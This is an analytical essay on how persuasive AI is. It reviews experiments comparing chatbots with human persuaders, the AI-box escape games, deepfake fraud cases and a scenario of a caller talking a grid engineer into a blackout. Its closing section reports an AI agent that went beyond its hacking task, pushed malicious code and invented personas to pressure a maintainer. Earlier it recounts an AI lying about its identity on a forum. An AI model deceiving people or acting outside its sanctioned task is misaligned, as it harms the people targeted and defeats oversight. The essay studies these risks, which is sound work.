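The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI began replying in under a second and wrote 294 words. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of its messages to about 92 seconds and cut them to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6. People talked with the slowed AI for as many turns as with the fast one, so the number of turns doesn't explain the fast AI's lead.

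Targets mainly noticed that the slowed AI gave them less information. They rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower than for the unrestricted AI. They rated how well it understood them only 7 points lower, and it seemed more human to them. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

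The number of claims also predicted how persuasive conversations were. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasive effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect any advantage for AI. The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor, accounting for 75% of the variation. Targets were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with the target's sense that the persuader had lied.

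The evidence is strong that throughput affects persuasiveness, but weaker that the number of claims does. The researchers assigned the speed and length limits at random, so the limits must have caused the loss of persuasiveness. They didn't assign the number of claims at random, and people who make many claims may differ in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular target, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a good case.

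Chen and colleagues used the same instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply information, and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, it made three of the four models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Supplying more information is probably a good strategy in many typed conversations, but it doesn't reliably help every model.

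If the AI beat the debaters because it produced more words in the same time, its lead may be much smaller on the telephone. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute. People usually speak at about 150 words a minute, so a human would produce more than four times as many words by talking. An AI could not speak much faster than that and still be understood. In the call to the engineer, then, the AI would lose most of the advantage it had over the debaters, and it would need to be better at choosing its words.

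### Signing and giving

Persuading someone to act can require a different approach from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without revealing that it was trying to. Conversations with it averaged seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

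The versions of the AI that moved opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, at 16.2 pp, compared with 23.7 pp for an AI that could combine seven strategies. The correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing was close to zero in both experiments (0.05 and 0.18). Those correlations rest on only 15 and 8 versions, so a moderate link is still possible. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.5.

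Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, which helps explain the difference. The AI mostly got people to do something they already approved of but hadn't got round to. The effect of 20 percentage points on petition signing therefore gives almost no indication of how likely an engineer is to comply with a request to cut off a city if he thinks that's a terrible idea.

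The effect was also weaker when the action took more effort. Participants could raise money for the campaign by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

People may be much easier to steer on a choice where few have a strong preference, such as which of five books to take, than on an issue like immigration. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked a book under five conditions. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across conditions, compared with the 20% expected if people had picked at random.

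The last of the four experiments with expert persuaders also measured an action, donating to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and the AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to that charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and the AI raised it by 21.3, a lead of 14.7 points. An earlier version of the paper gave a lead of 10.8 points, which Clark reported in *Import AI 462*.

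Since the bonus was £1, each percentage point is a penny. The AI was more than three times as effective as professionals working for a cause they knew well, but its advantage came to less than 15 pence per person. Linch thinks the paper overstates this result because people may treat fractions of a pound very differently from sums they would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the stakes low and say the results might differ for large or recurring donations. The experiment is still better evidence than a rating because participants gave up money they could have kept, but it can't show how the effect changes when agreeing costs more.

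### How fast the effect fades

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp straight after the conversation to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was down to 1.5 pp.

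Earlier studies had followed people for a shorter time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In experiments on candidates for election, about a third remained after a month in the United States, according to David Rand, one of the researchers, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If an effect lost 60% of whatever was left every month, only about one part in ten thousand would survive for ten months, far less than the 1.9 pp found in September. Much of the loss therefore seems to come early, and a small remainder lasts much longer. (The figures come from different models and issues, so the shape of this curve is only a guess.)

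Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect would not have lasted for months if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 pp that remained, but a weaker one about the 11 pp that disappeared, some of which may have been politeness. Politeness can't easily explain why the AI beat the humans, though, because the targets had the same reason to be polite to both.

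About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time, but the charity kept the earlier donations.

Fading would hardly matter in the call to the engineer, but half or more of the effect on the voter may be gone by election day. Another conversation might renew the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations sustain it or add to it.

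### Voices, volunteers and lies

There is still little evidence from spoken conversations. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a test in which 24 people talked aloud with an AI while reading a transcript on screen. The AI changed their opinions more than a control conversation did, but 24 people are far too few to measure the effect precisely. *The Sound of Persuasion* tested whether a male or a female voice was more persuasive by having AI agents argue about politics with 4,300 people over the telephone. Overall, the choice of voice made no difference. Neither experiment compared an AI with a skilled human speaker, the comparison that matters most for the call to the engineer.

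Hackenburg and colleagues note that a voice could help a human persuader more than an AI if rapport or standing matters a lot, but they cite two large studies that make this less likely. In one, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text. In the other, attentive and non-judgmental listening on a video call did not increase persuasion. They also point out that all the persuaders in their own work were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or family doctor may have more influence than any stranger, human or AI.

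Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Researchers pay people to take part in these conversations, at about £12 an hour in the recent British experiments. Few people would argue with a chatbot about planning law for 14 minutes without being paid. This is a serious objection to any forecast about millions of voters, but it applies less to the engineer, who has to answer the phone as part of the job.

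Linch doubts that the laboratory results show what AI can do in the world. He counts a much wider range of abilities as persuasion, including building relationships, diplomacy and founding new ideologies, and he rates current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. He gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had so far than to the experiments. That seems reasonable for persuasion in this broad sense, but AI's small apparent influence is weaker evidence about what a single conversation can do. AI may seem to have had little influence because few people have tried to use it that way, or because nobody noticed when they did.

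He also suggests that experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers usually can't let it lie freely. OpenAI had people rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of an internet forum where members try to change one another's views, and it scored better than about 78% of human contributors. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran the same model on the forum itself, where its accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of users. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much lying helps. But in the live test, the AI claimed at different times to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The caller who pretends to be from the national grid uses a similar deception, and experiments in which an AI argues openly for a policy don't measure how well that works.

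### Five questions for any such result

1. What was the comparison? A result needs a control group, and a claim to beat humans also needs humans doing the same task. Chen and colleagues meant to show people a campaign video about the minimum wage, but a fault left the screen blank. They had to take the human figure from an earlier survey and adjust it for differences between the two groups.
2. What did it cost to agree? A rating is free and a petition takes a minute. The engineer could lose his job.
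3. How long did the effect have to last, and did anyone measure it that late? An effect that fades within a month is long enough for one irreversible act and of little use for keeping a government popular.
4. Who volunteered, and who dropped out? Roughly two thirds of the people in the three opinion experiments answered again in September 2026. They returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, which makes the comparison between the two fairly safe. People who would never join a paid survey are missing from both groups.
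5. What did people do afterwards? In the election experiments that Vanguard reported, about one person in ten in Canada and Poland named a different choice when asked how they would vote that day. Rand himself cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

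## How much more persuasive than people a superintelligence could be

In typed conversations about public policy, AI already beats expert human persuaders by 4 to 6 percentage points. A superintelligence might widen that lead enormously, or fifteen minutes of conversation might not be able to influence a person much more than it already does. No superintelligence exists to test, so the evidence consists of general arguments and measurements of much weaker systems.

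People who argue about this limit often mean different things by "superhuman persuasion". They may picture a very good salesman or a voice that can make anybody do anything. The table separates six grades of ability, with an invented example of what an AI at each grade might get from the engineer on night duty.

| Grade | What the persuader can do | What the engineer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Below most people | Win agreement to well-supported claims | Accept that a storm is coming |
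| Ordinary person | Match a friend who wants a favour, or a good car salesman | Stay on the line and look something up |
| Most charismatic people known | Give some listeners a new cause to live for | Break a rule for a cause he now believes in |
| Charisma in bulk | Do the same to a great many people at once, with words chosen for each | The same, along with engineers elsewhere |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Disconnect the city and be unable to say why |
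| Complete control | Produce any action the body is capable of | Anything at all |

Today's chatbots don't fit neatly into one row. They beat experts at one narrow task, but most people would still do more for a friend than for a chatbot.

The last two rows have very little support. Some state of the engineer's brain would presumably make him walk to the switch and open it, but a caller would have to produce that state using only sound. Scientists can set off seizures in rats by shining light on nerve cells, but they first have to make the cells sensitive to light and get the light into the brain. A seizure is also surely easier to cause than a walk to a particular switch, because it is a general breakdown. Human hypnotists need willing subjects, and some of those subjects may only be playing along. The third row is possible, since a few people have managed it, though usually over months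 and with listeners who were already looking for a cause.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. It's hard to believe that the caller could talk an engineer into causing a blackout by honest argument alone, but easier if he may also lie about who he is, offer money or threaten to reveal a secret. Human fraudsters use all of these methods, so a fair comparison has to allow them for both people and the AI.

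### Why the ceiling might be low

Barak and Edelman doubt that a superintelligence would be much better than people at social manipulation, because they think an advantage in intelligence soon stops helping. They give the examples of trying to get a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

Several readers objected. One said he is clearly better than a dog would be at getting the bone from another dog, because he can distract it or offer it something it wants more. Another said that people get dogs to do many things through years of training. He added that someone tugging at a bone isn't using anything like humanity's full powers, whereas a company that uses statistics to get more clicks on its advertisements might be. The fastest ways to get a toy from a child, such as telling a terrifying story about monsters inside it, don't come to mind because they might count as abuse. Vanessa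 Kosoy likewise thought it would probably not be hard to get the bone by completely ruthless intimidation.

These replies show that a cleverer creature can get its way, but usually with the help of something besides cleverness, such as a steak, several years of training or a raised hand. A caller with fifteen minutes has no time to train anybody, and he can only promise a reward or describe a threat. But unlike the dog's owner, he has a target who understands language. The engineer can understand and act on a false report that a transformer is about to explode, while a dog can't even be told that its bone is poisoned. The reader who mentioned training also pointed out that nobody can persuade a rock of anything, because it has no mind. If a more complex mind gives a persuader more to work with, a person may be easier to persuade than a dog.

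The ceiling may also be low because the system can receive and send very little information during a call. A chess program far stronger than any human can still lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces. Similarly, the caller knows only what he found out beforehand and what he hears, and he can only talk. If he speaks for half of a fifteen-minute call at 150 words a minute, he can say about 1,100 words. That's enough to teach someone a fact, but it seems far too little to make a contented person give up everything they care about.

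The caller's difficulty is finding a sequence of words that has the effect he wants. Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^40 sequences, though most of them are nonsense. Researchers can make image-recognition software mistake a cat for a lorry by changing a picture so slightly that no person would notice. To do this, they normally need to know how the software works inside or test a great many pictures on it. The caller can't see inside the engineer's brain, and every failed attempt makes the engineer more suspicious.

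A short message can have a large effect if it fits what the listener already wants and believes. A shout of "fire" can empty a theatre because everyone inside already wants to stay alive. The engineer wants to protect the network and believes that the national grid sometimes gives urgent instructions, so the caller only has to invent an emergency. The brevity of a call is a good reason to doubt that it could give someone entirely new aims, but little reason to doubt that it could misdirect the aims they already have.

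A system that can only talk also has little to trade. People often do things for one another in return for money, company or status, or because they will have to face each other again. Someone sends his mother flowers partly because she would be hurt if he didn't, but he can stop talking to a chatbot without worrying about seeing it again. An AI could earn some loyalty by giving good advice for months, but not in a single call to a stranger. It might also lose influence if people dismissed whatever they knew came from a machine. There is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

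The remaining argument for a low ceiling on persuasion comes from natural selection. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who were persuasive or hard to fool have probably had more allies and more children. Few of our ancestors gained anything from proving theorems. Evolution may therefore have brought people much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, which would leave an AI less room to outdo them at persuasion.

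Kosoy's general answer to such arguments is that no amount of selection led evolution to invent the wheel, let alone a nuclear reactor. Hares have been under pressure to outrun foxes for millions of years, but this doesn't help them against a car. Similarly, people evolved to resist persuasion by other people, who tire, forget what they said and have reputations to lose, rather than by an AI that can write 294 words in the time it takes to blink. I see no way to infer the limit of persuasion from our evolutionary history, though the argument does give some reason to expect superhuman persuasion later than superhuman mathematics.

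### Why the ceiling might be high

A superintelligence could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add perfect recall, endless patience and close attention to every hesitation in the listener's voice. People who think far greater persuasion is possible doubt that such a system would stop at the level of the best humans so far. They often point to leaders who won over whole nations, but those leaders had years, crowds and organisations to help them.

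A more precise version of the argument is that great persuaders succeed with different people. One wins over the lonely and another the ambitious, so a system with all their skills would succeed with nearly everybody. The gain depends on how much the groups they persuade overlap. If ten persuaders all succeed with the same gullible fifth of people, combining their skills adds nothing. If each succeeds with a fifth of people independently of the others, 89% of people (1 − 0.8^10) would be persuaded by at least one of them.

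The petition experiments included a small test of this. Hackenburg and colleagues tried seven separate strategies for getting people to sign, such as helping them plan exactly how to do it or getting them to agree to small things first. They also let an AI combine all seven freely. The combination raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. If the strategies had worked on very different people, and the AI could tell who needed which, combining them should have helped much more. But the same AI models carried out every strategy, so the test did not combine the skills of the world's best persuaders.

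Personal data might help a system choose its approach. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it. They told the AI the target's initial opinion and her reasons for it, they trained models on conversations labelled with nine further facts such as age and party, and they trained a second model to pick replies suited to the individual. The average gain was 0.43 pp, and no method gained more than 1 pp. Nine facts are very little compared with years of someone's private messages, so richer data might help more. Personal data could also make a lie more believable in the call to the engineer, for example if the caller knows the name of the engineer's manager and which line is under repair tonight. None of these experiments tested that use.

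While the engineer is finishing a sentence, a superintelligence could also compose thousands of replies and try each on a simulated listener. Human brains may be chaotic, which would limit how closely a simulation can follow one person, but even a rough simulation might show which replies tend to work. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a simple form of this in 2025. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made openly available models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, but added only 0.63 points for leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because the commercial models' replies were more alike.

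Rehearsing more replies before choosing the best one would bring diminishing returns unless the replies also became more varied. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve and the system judges them perfectly, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical reply. The best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations better, so the system needs more than eighty times as many replies to double its gain. A superintelligence might avoid this by thinking of kinds of replies that current models never produce.

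Voice, images and video would give the system more ways to influence people. Video adds little when a stranger argues about politics, but a convincing imitation of someone's sister could exploit trust built over decades. An AI wouldn't need exceptional eloquence for this, and human fraudsters can use the same software.

People's preferences are also inconsistent, which a persuader can exploit without changing anyone's values. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A trader could charge him a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until he ran out of money. More realistically, the engineer would refuse to "cut off the city" but might agree to "isolate a damaged line before it burns", though both mean opening the same switch. A superintelligence could be much better than people at finding the description that gets someone to agree. It's unclear how well this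 would work when a lot is at stake, since people usually think harder about such choices and may ask a colleague.

### What larger models and persuasion training have added

A high ceiling on persuasiveness would seem more likely if persuasiveness rose steeply as models grew. Two large studies have measured this. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) showed 25,982 people 720 messages about American political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and a model that always does both can't become more persuasive that way.

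The 2025 experiments used conversations instead of single messages and found clearer gains. The table shows what each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training, all models | 1.59 |
| The same, for models with identical conversational training | 1.83 |
| The same, for models as their developers trained them | 0.32 (may be zero) |
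| Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (may be zero) |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, openly available models | 2.32 |
| The same, for leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using information about the target | 0.43 |

Persuasiveness often depended more on how developers trained a model after its initial training than on the model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp, compared with 8.6 pp for an older version. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which outside estimates put at several times GPT-4o's size or more, had effects of 10.5 and 9.1 pp. Choosing among replies raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 to 9 pp, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. So a few large companies probably won't remain the only ones with AI as persuasive as today's, whatever the upper limit on persuasion is.

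At 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation, doubling the newer GPT-4o's effect by size alone would take about 25 million times as much computation. This is a reason to doubt that bigger versions of the 2025 models would become overwhelming persuaders, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence would, because it might use methods that none of the tested models had.

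The 2026 contest with expert persuaders is also consistent with slow growth in persuasiveness. The six AI models in its opinion experiments, some much newer than the 2025 models, had an average effect of 12.9 percentage points. The most persuasive 2025 model had an effect only slightly smaller, 11.8 points, even though AI improved very quickly at mathematics and programming in the meantime. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different policy proposals and measures of opinion.

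Differences between experiments can easily hide growth in AI's persuasiveness or make it appear to grow when it hasn't. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a combination of factors, including the model, the topic and whether people could reply, accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies comparing language models with people. Health topics, for example, produced larger effects than politics.

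One possible reason for slow growth is that persuasion is hard to practise. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program in seconds, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. But they have to ask people whether a reply persuaded them. Developers can buy tens of thousands of these answers about public policy, but nobody can run that many trials in which engineers decide whether to cut off a real city. A criminal group using AI for telephone fraud would get closer to this kind of practice, because it would learn from every call what people can be talked into when their own money is at risk.

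### How much more claims could add

The 2026 experiments allow a rough estimate of how far one known method could go. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims in a conversation. On such a line, every doubling of the claims adds the same amount. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and was 4.2 pp more persuasive than the slowed AI, which made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues don't extend the line any further, so the following arithmetic is not theirs:

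gain per doubling = 4.2 / log₂(37/12) = 4.2 / 1.62 ≈ 2.6 pp

An AI that made 74 claims would gain another 2.6 pp, and one that made 148 would gain 5.2 pp. Given the confidence interval around the 4.2 pp, the gain per doubling could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 pp. The calculation also assumes that the number of claims explains the whole difference between the two AIs, but the slowed AI's messages differed in speed and length too.

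The 2025 experiments give some reason to expect diminishing returns from extra claims. In those experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, 25 extra claims would add 7.5 points, but in 2026 a difference of about 25 claims was associated with only 4.2 points.

Reading speed limits how many doublings can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI wrote six replies of about 294 words each, or about 1,760 words in 14 minutes. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the target spends seven of those minutes reading. If she read for all 14 minutes and never answered, she could read 3,500 words, about one doubling.

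The AI could fit in more claims by using fewer words for each. It currently uses about 48 words per claim. Cutting this to 24 would allow a second doubling of the number of claims, and cutting it to 12 would allow a third. The AI would then make almost 300 claims, or one every three seconds, and its effect would rise by 7.8 pp, from about 13 to about 21. This trend would probably stop holding well before that, because the target would be reading a list of assertions with no chance to reply, and conversations have been much more persuasive than plain messages.

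The same method would be less persuasive by telephone than in text. A caller with 1,100 words, using 48 per claim, could make about 23 claims and would be roughly 1.8 percentage points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI in the experiments.

These figures limit only what an AI can gain by making more claims, not what it could gain by choosing better ones, winning trust faster or using a method nobody has thought of. The slowed AI only matched the coached debaters, which suggests that it chose its words about as well as they did. A superintelligence might choose far better, and extrapolating from current models' results can't show how much that would add. The rating scale also leaves plenty of room for larger effects, since more than half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking with the AI.

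### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act against his interests

Even if we knew the most that a conversation could change people's opinions, we would not know how much it could change their actions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that versions of the conversation from which people said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. Making more claims may therefore not help a caller persuade the engineer to open a switch.

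The choice of strategy also mattered less for actions than for opinions. The least effective strategy still raised signing about two thirds as much as the most effective, whereas some strategies had no detectable effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in getting people to act may be getting them to engage. If so, a cleverer persuader might gain little once the conversation has begun, at least for small acts that people already approve of.

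The acts in these experiments all required little sacrifice, but the engineer would be acting against a strong interest, unless the caller deceived him about what was at stake. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real consequences, so there is the least evidence about the limit on persuasion that matters most for the call.

Some people think it hardly matters how persuasive an AI could ultimately become, because it would need only a small advantage over humans to cause large harms. They imagine an AI that is likeable but no mastermind, and that wins the trust of a few talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. It could also target the people most inclined to trust it, perhaps including the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well. Some users have already become so attached to chatbots that they have damaged their own lives. Sceptics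 answer that people already compete fiercely for power and, unlike software, change their behaviour after an attack. This argument is stronger for a campaign lasting years than for a call that ends before anyone notices the attack.

In a simple model, a small advantage in persuasion multiplies successes most for requests that people rarely grant. Suppose a good human caller can get one engineer in a thousand to grant an extreme request, and that engineers' resistance to such requests follows a bell curve. A caller who can overcome half a standard deviation more resistance would succeed with about one engineer in 210, and one who can overcome a full standard deviation more would succeed with about one in 55. Nearly all engineers would still refuse, but even the smaller advantage would make success almost five times as likely. If half of all engineers would grant a request to the human caller,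 that smaller advantage would raise the share only to 69%.

Nobody knows whether resistance follows a bell curve. Good training might produce a large group of engineers who refuse every such request, however skilful the caller. Even if resistance does follow a bell curve, human fraudsters could match the fivefold gain from the smaller margin by calling about five times as many engineers.

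## Judging the risk when one person's act is enough

The engineer on night duty has to agree only once, so the average effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured are a poor guide to what he will do. Suppose a caller tries a hundred engineers, makes ninety-nine more determined to refuse, and persuades the last one to open the switch. A city loses power, even though the caller's average effect on the engineers' opinions may well be negative.

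What counts is whether the most compliant of the people with the necessary authority says yes. If each of n people has the same compliance probability p, and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them complies is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all refuse. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that they all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the caller succeeds 63% of the time even though every engineer is 99% reliable.

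Real engineers differ in how likely they are to comply, which helps a caller who can try them all. If ten of the hundred would comply with probability 0.1 and the rest never would, the average is still 0.01, but the chance of at least one success rises to 65%. If one engineer would always comply and the other ninety-nine never would, success is certain. A caller who could identify that engineer in advance would need only one call, so choosing the right person to call may help him more than knowing what to say.

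However, n is small for many jobs in which one person's act is enough. Perhaps four people can disconnect a particular city, and only one of them is at work tonight. At p = 0.01, four attempts give about a 4% chance of success. The risk is highest when the caller doesn't care which city goes dark or which company loses its money, because n then includes people in many cities or companies.

### When one refusal warns the rest

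The formula overstates the danger if people who refuse tell others. Suppose the caller rings the hundred engineers one after another, and each one who refuses has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. His chance of success then falls from 63% to about 9%, because the alarm usually comes long before he reaches an engineer who would have agreed.

Ordinary employees can provide this kind of alarm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), researchers tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months with simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. They also gave the employees a button for reporting suspicious messages. The reports were enough to detect new campaigns quickly, employees kept reporting throughout the study, and the extra work for the company was acceptable.

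An AI that can hold a hundred conversations at once could avoid much of this problem, while a human fraudster would need about a hundred accomplices to do the same. If the AI calls all the engineers in the same minute, they have no time to warn each other, and its chance of success returns to 63%, provided that the first engineer to agree acts before the first alarm takes effect.

Attempts can also fail together without any alarm, as repeated calls to one strict company might. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the engineers saw a news report about such calls this morning, in which case p is 0, and that p is otherwise 0.02. The average p is still 0.01, but the chance that at least one of a hundred calls succeeds is now only 43%.

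### The AI-box games

The hardest quantity to estimate is p for someone who has firmly decided to refuse. In March 2002, Yudkowsky tried to settle an argument about this with a game. He played an AI confined to a computer that could communicate only by text, and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked in a private chat channel, with a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky would have owed Russell $10 if the AI had stayed confined, but Russell let it out. That July, David McFadzean played gatekeeper with $20 at stake and also let it out.

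The players agreed beforehand on only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game and says he had followed them voluntarily in both games. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may ever reveal what was said.

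People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Others tried the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He then wrote his own version of the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in. Another person who played the AI lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

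Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are weak evidence of how often such persuasion works. Even if his five opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They were far from random, since they had all volunteered for a game about AI escaping. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had meant not to care about the money because he wanted to see how it was done. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Someone else pointed out that a bet distorts the game in the other direction, because a gatekeeper convinced that his character should release the AI will still refuse if it costs him $5,000. A real guard would have real reasons to refuse and possibly to agree, such as a sick relative whom the AI promises to cure. Neither version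 of the game reproduces those reasons.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts of the games secret so that onlookers couldn't read one and decide that they would never have given in. But without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or chose to lose so that other people would take the danger seriously.

If the reports are honest, some people who could not imagine being talked into it gave in within a few hours to a human who could only type. An engineer's assurance that he would never open the switch is therefore weak evidence that he wouldn't.

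The rules also remove nearly everything that protects a real organisation. The gatekeeper alone decides on the release and may not consult anyone. If he asks for a week to think, the other player can announce that the week has passed. The engineer, by contrast, can hang up after one minute, ring a colleague or find his supervisor. Yudkowsky suggested versions where a whole committee has to agree, or where a gatekeeper can report the conversation to the others, but he left them for other people to try.

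### A theft, a refusal and a two-year deception

Cases of fraud and sabotage show what people do when the consequences are real. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction. The message seemed to come from the chief financial officer in London. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call in which he saw the financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, computer-made imitations of real people. Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that all the money had gone by the time the police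 heard about the fraud on 29 January.

The video call involved hardly any conversation. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, reports that the police believe the fraudsters made the video beforehand from public recordings of the officer. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by text message. They seem to have needed very little eloquence, because the employee believed the order came from his superior.

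The same answer describes a second case, in May 2024, in which someone posing as a financial officer spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting and told an employee of a trading company to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police advise people to test a caller by asking him to turn his head, asking questions that only the real person could answer, and checking with a phone call. A capable AI that controlled the picture and replied instantly would probably defeat the first test and sometimes the second. It would have much less advantage against the third, because the employee would be speaking to someone else.

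These cases don't show how likely a person is to comply. Police had counted only three deepfake frauds of this general kind in Hong Kong by the end of May 2024, and nobody knows how many employees received a similar call and hung up. Even the $25.6 million theft from Arup fell well short of ruining the company, which said its financial stability and operations were not affected.

In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) tried to persuade a real person without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 came from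 Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent proposed a harmful change to myNetwork, a small, freely available program, and invented people to pressure its maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, noticed the change and posted a public warning. According to Reuters (2026), the agent replied under one false name that Demir was mistaken, then posed as a second person, an engineer in Germany, who agreed with the first. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.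 The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer directly, without success.

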